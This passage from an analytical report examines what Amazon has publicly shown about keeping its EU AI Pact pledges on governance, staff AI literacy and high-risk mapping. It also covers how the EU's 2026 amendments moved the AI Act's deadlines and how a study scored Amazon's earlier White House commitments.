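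Some of the criticism in the coverage was about the Act rather than the pact. Silicon Republic ended its article on the signing with remarks that Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, had made earlier in the year. "Companies get to decide whether their systems are high risk or not," Shrishak said, adding that even high-risk systems would only have to pass a self-assessment. Shrishak concluded that the law's worth would depend on strong enforcement. ETCentric then repeated the point about self-assessment in its report on the pact. This criticism applies whether or not a company signs the pact, but the mapping pledge relies on the same kind of self-classification, and no regulator enforces the pledge.

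## What Amazon has shown since signing

The pact's only built-in check is the report each signatory owes the AI Office after twelve months. Amazon signed at the launch in September 2024, so its report was due around the end of September 2025. On 15 December 2025, the European Commission announced that the AI Office had received 105 reports and that all signatories had "initiated internal processes" to meet the core commitments. The Commission did not name the companies that had reported.

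### The twelve-month reports

It is fairer to compare the 105 reports with the number of companies that had signed by the end of 2024 than with all of the more than 230 signatories, because many companies joined during 2025 and did not yet owe a report. More than 130 had signed by November 2024, so at most about four in five of the reports due had arrived. The others were late, unless the AI Office was counting the companies' twelve months from a later date. Amazon probably did report, since most companies in its position had, but the figures don't confirm it.

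The claim about all signatories is harder to accept, because the AI Office had reports from fewer than half of them. The office may have heard from others at workshops, but the Commission doesn't explain how it knew what the remaining 125 or so had done. Starting an internal process is also an easy standard to meet, since a company that had just asked someone to draft a governance strategy would meet it, as would one that had finished its strategy a year earlier.

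The Commission's positive summary of the reports describes awareness campaigns, tailored training and guidelines for everyday AI use. It says many participants expanded their activities or moved faster than planned, often because of exchanges with peers. This is the most direct official evidence that the pact changed what companies did, but it includes no numbers or examples and relies on companies' accounts of their own work. The Commission also found that signatories frequently adapted processes they already had for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This suggests that a company with a large privacy department, such as Amazon, could meet much of the governance commitment with little new work.

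(Even the Commission's breakdown of signatories by origin, 63% from the EU and 23% from the United States, leaves Amazon's place unclear. Its entry on the list names a Luxembourg subsidiary, so it could be in either group.)

That leaves Amazon's own publications, two of which are especially useful. One is Duffer's June 2025 post on AWS's Machine Learning Blog, a post that other sites have since copied. The other is Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), dated 4 November 2025. The Hiroshima process is a voluntary scheme in which AI developers answer a standard questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes the answers.

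AWS mentions the pact in half a sentence of the blog post and doesn't describe anything Amazon did because of it. The other items on the list are mostly products and customer guidance, so the signature serves mainly as a credential.

### Governance

The other half of that sentence contains better evidence. AWS writes that it was the first major cloud provider to announce accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The standard requires a company to have an AI policy and clear responsibilities, to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and to audit its own arrangements regularly. "Accredited" means that an accreditation body has approved the outside auditor. These arrangements come close to what the pact calls an AI governance strategy, and an auditor outside Amazon has checked them.

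The certificate's scope is narrow, however. As first announced, it covered four services:

- Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models
- Amazon Q Business, an assistant for office work
- Amazon Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents
- Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text

AWS sells all four to other organisations, so a certificate for them is not evidence about AI in Amazon's shop, warehouses or recruitment. The pledge may not cover the cloud business at all.

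The pact probably did not lead to the certificate, given the timing. On 5 December 2024, ten weeks after the signing, AWS News' *Advancing AI trust with new responsible AI tools, capabilities, and resources* (2024) listed the certificate among AWS's achievements. Auditors certify a management system that is already running, so AWS must have started the work well before September. The certificate is good evidence that part of Amazon has AI governance, but it provides almost no evidence that the pact improved that governance.

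It doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act either. Companies get a legal presumption of compliance only from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to the October 2026 version of the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025), those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first such standard, on quality management for AI providers, in October 2026.

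Amazon's G7 report describes a central Responsible AI Governance team that works with similar teams across the company to review and update policies. These teams set requirements for the employees who build AI systems, then assess their progress on matters such as fairness, privacy and safety. If the description is accurate, Amazon has at least the teams and processes that a governance strategy would need.

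But Amazon's answers on governance don't mention the AI Act, even though the pact's governance pledge includes working towards compliance with it. The report also focuses on Amazon Nova, the company's family of general-purpose models, which the pact doesn't cover. Amazon describes tests of whether a Nova model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and it names outside firms that took part. The company gives much less detail about how it governs the AI tools its own managers and recruiters use, which are closer to what the pact is about.

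### AI literacy

Amazon's public material on AI literacy mixes staff training with courses for customers. The pledge covers only employees and others who deal with AI systems on the company's behalf, so it does not cover customers learning to use Bedrock.

Amazon writes in the G7 report that it offers "numerous opportunities to develop AI literacy among our workforce". It lists custom training with the teams that run its services, courses from AWS Machine Learning University, and practical training with scientists and outside partners. Company platforms track which training each employee has taken. Amazon doesn't say how many people took the courses, whether any were compulsory, or whether they reached staff in non-technical jobs.

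The last point matters most for the pledge, which asks companies to consider the context in which people use AI. A recruiter can work with ranked CVs without knowing how to train a model, but needs to know that the ranking can be wrong, what kinds of applicants it might treat unfairly and when to overrule it. Amazon may well teach this, but it doesn't mention it in its answer.

The free courses that AWS advertises in its June 2025 post are for customers and the wider public, and cover security, compliance, governance and the basics of responsible AI. They overlap with Amazon's internal training, some of which is open to outsiders. The courses don't count towards the core commitment as worded, but the European Commission lists free training among the ways in which signatories went beyond it. On that generous reading, Amazon could get credit for courses that are also good marketing for its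 cloud services.

Signatories could also publicise their training through the European Commission's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025), whose January 2025 version drew on a survey that the AI Office had sent only to companies that had made pledges. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Human centric Ikea nabs spot in European Commission’s Repository of AI Literacy* (2025) reports that Ingka Group, the largest Ikea retailer, appears in the repository and participates in the pact. Neither AWS's June 2025 post nor Amazon's G7 answer on staff training mentions the repository.

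Being listed in the repository would prove little, because the Commission neither evaluates nor endorses the practices it publishes. Not being listed would prove even less, because most signatories can't have had an example there. The repository contained a little over 40 examples when the Commission relaunched it in November 2025, according to the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *Updated Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025).

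Both of Amazon's documents also date from after February 2025, when its literacy pledge ended. They describe what Amazon was doing once the law required it to train people, not what it did voluntarily before then.

### The high-risk map

Neither document contains a map of high-risk systems or says that Amazon has made one. The pledge doesn't require publication, so this isn't evidence that Amazon broke it. Few companies would volunteer something as sensitive as a list of every AI system they use to hire, evaluate or schedule workers. Still, Amazon could have announced that the mapping was finished, or how many systems it had found, without naming any.

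In its post, AWS writes of its services that "none are designed or intended for practices prohibited under the EU AI Act". AWS could responsibly write this only after comparing its services with the list of banned practices. It makes no similar statement about high-risk uses.

The law may eventually make part of such a map public. The Act requires providers to register high-risk systems in an EU database, along with systems that fall in a high-risk area but that they consider harmless enough to escape the strict rules. The EU's 2026 amending law reduced the information required for those exempted systems but kept the duty to register them. If Amazon developed a CV-ranking tool after the high-risk rules started to apply, outsiders could learn of it from the database. They would be less likely to learn of a tool that Amazon bought, because the provider would register it, not Amazon.

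### Traces of the optional commitments

It is not public whether Amazon chose any of the pact's optional commitments, but it does some of the things on the list, most clearly marking AI-generated content. According to the G7 report, Amazon's Nova models put invisible watermarks in the images and videos they generate and a nearly imperceptible one in generated speech. Amazon also attaches Content Credentials, which are metadata about a file's origin, to pictures from its image generators. It lists nothing comparable for text, which the optional commitment also covers.

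AWS also publishes "AI Service Cards", which describe a service's intended uses and limits for customers. The cards resemble the instructions that developers commit to giving deployers.

Again, the pact is an unlikely cause. Amazon had promised the White House in 2023 that it would mark AI-generated audio and images. On 12 September 2024, thirteen days before the Commission announced the pact's signatories, Amazon announced that it was joining the steering committee of the group behind Content Credentials. These practices also mostly concern products Amazon sells. The two documents contain no similar evidence that Amazon has acted on the optional commitments that would matter most to its workers and job applicants, such as explaining adverse decisions.

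### How the deadlines moved

While companies were carrying out their pledges, the EU changed the law they were preparing for. The Commission published its proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November 2025. The final regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have started to apply. These are the dates now in force for the duties closest to Amazon's pledges:

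| Duty | Applies from | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Same date, but a weaker duty |
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Sixteen months later |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | A year later |

The EU justified the delay mainly by pointing to missing standards and member states that had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. On literacy, it cited the burden, especially on smaller firms, and stakeholders' experience that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of company.

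The delay extended the mapping commitment from less than two years to more than three, but signatories owe only one report, and Amazon's was due in September 2025. Amazon doesn't have to tell the AI Office anything further for the remaining 26 months or so of its pledge after that date. The delay also gave companies longer to join the pact, since they may sign until the Act fully applies, which the European Parliament now expects in August 2028. In October 2026, the European Commission's *AI Act* page still presented the pact as a current scheme.

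These changes drew partly on the signatories' feedback. The first reports, meant to show whether companies had kept their pledges, were due about eight weeks before the Commission published its proposal, so companies could also use them to tell the Commission which parts of the law they found too expensive.

This doesn't mean signatories wrote the amendments. The missing standards were a serious problem whether or not anyone had signed the pact, and companies had other ways to give their views. Ingka, for example, also responded to the Commission's public consultation on high-risk systems.

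In its June 2025 post, AWS cited a survey it had commissioned from the consultancy Strand Partners, in which 68% of European businesses said they struggled to understand their responsibilities under the Act. The businesses also estimated that 40% of their IT spending went on compliance-related costs. AWS called for more clarity about regulation and said it was in contact with EU institutions. It is unknown whether Amazon made the same argument in its pact report.

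Some changes in 2026 did not favour Amazon. The amended Act makes the AI Office the supervisor of AI systems embedded in very large online platforms, which include Amazon's European shop. With some exceptions, the office also supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when companies in the same group make both. This could include a product that one Amazon company builds on another's Nova model. Under the pact, the office had to accept whatever Amazon chose to report, but it can now order a company to give it access to the systems it supervises and explain them, and it can fine a company that supplies misleading information.

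### Amazon's record on its White House promises

Amazon's record on an earlier set of voluntary promises is better documented. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had accepted the White House commitments. Amazon and six others were the first to accept them, in July 2023.

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models for dangerous behaviour. Two of them scored each company separately, using only material the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

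Amazon scored 66.7%, or 20 of the 30 points, level with Meta and behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. This was above the group average of 53.3% but slightly below the 69.0% average for the seven companies that signed first. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%.

Amazon got full marks for watermarking and related work. The points it missed include those for sharing non-public information with the government and for showing that its testing covered all the risks named in the commitments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned those points.

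A zero can mean that a company broke its promise, that it did the work but didn't publish it, or that the researchers didn't find the document. The scoring was also lenient, because companies got credit for a constructive step even if something else they did conflicted with it.

The study is only indirect evidence about the pact. The White House commitments were largely about powerful generative models, which the pact excludes, and the researchers stopped collecting documents about three months after Amazon signed. The study mostly suggests that Amazon tends to publish a fair amount about its voluntary commitments, though less than the leading AI labs do. If the pact's core commitments were scored the same way from the two Amazon documents, the company would probably get one point for governance, one for literacy and none for mapping.

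Wang and colleagues also recommend that companies publish a report on each commitment, perhaps six months after making it, and say whether they changed anything as a result. The pact includes a report, but it doesn't have to be public.

### Later voluntary schemes

Amazon signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models in August 2025, the month the Act's rules for those models began to apply. The code helps a company show that it is meeting duties it already has, though unlike a harmonised standard, it doesn't create a presumption of compliance. For a company that sells its own models in Europe, that help is a much more practical reason to sign than anything the pact offered. Amazon did not sign the White House's voluntary accord of September 2026.
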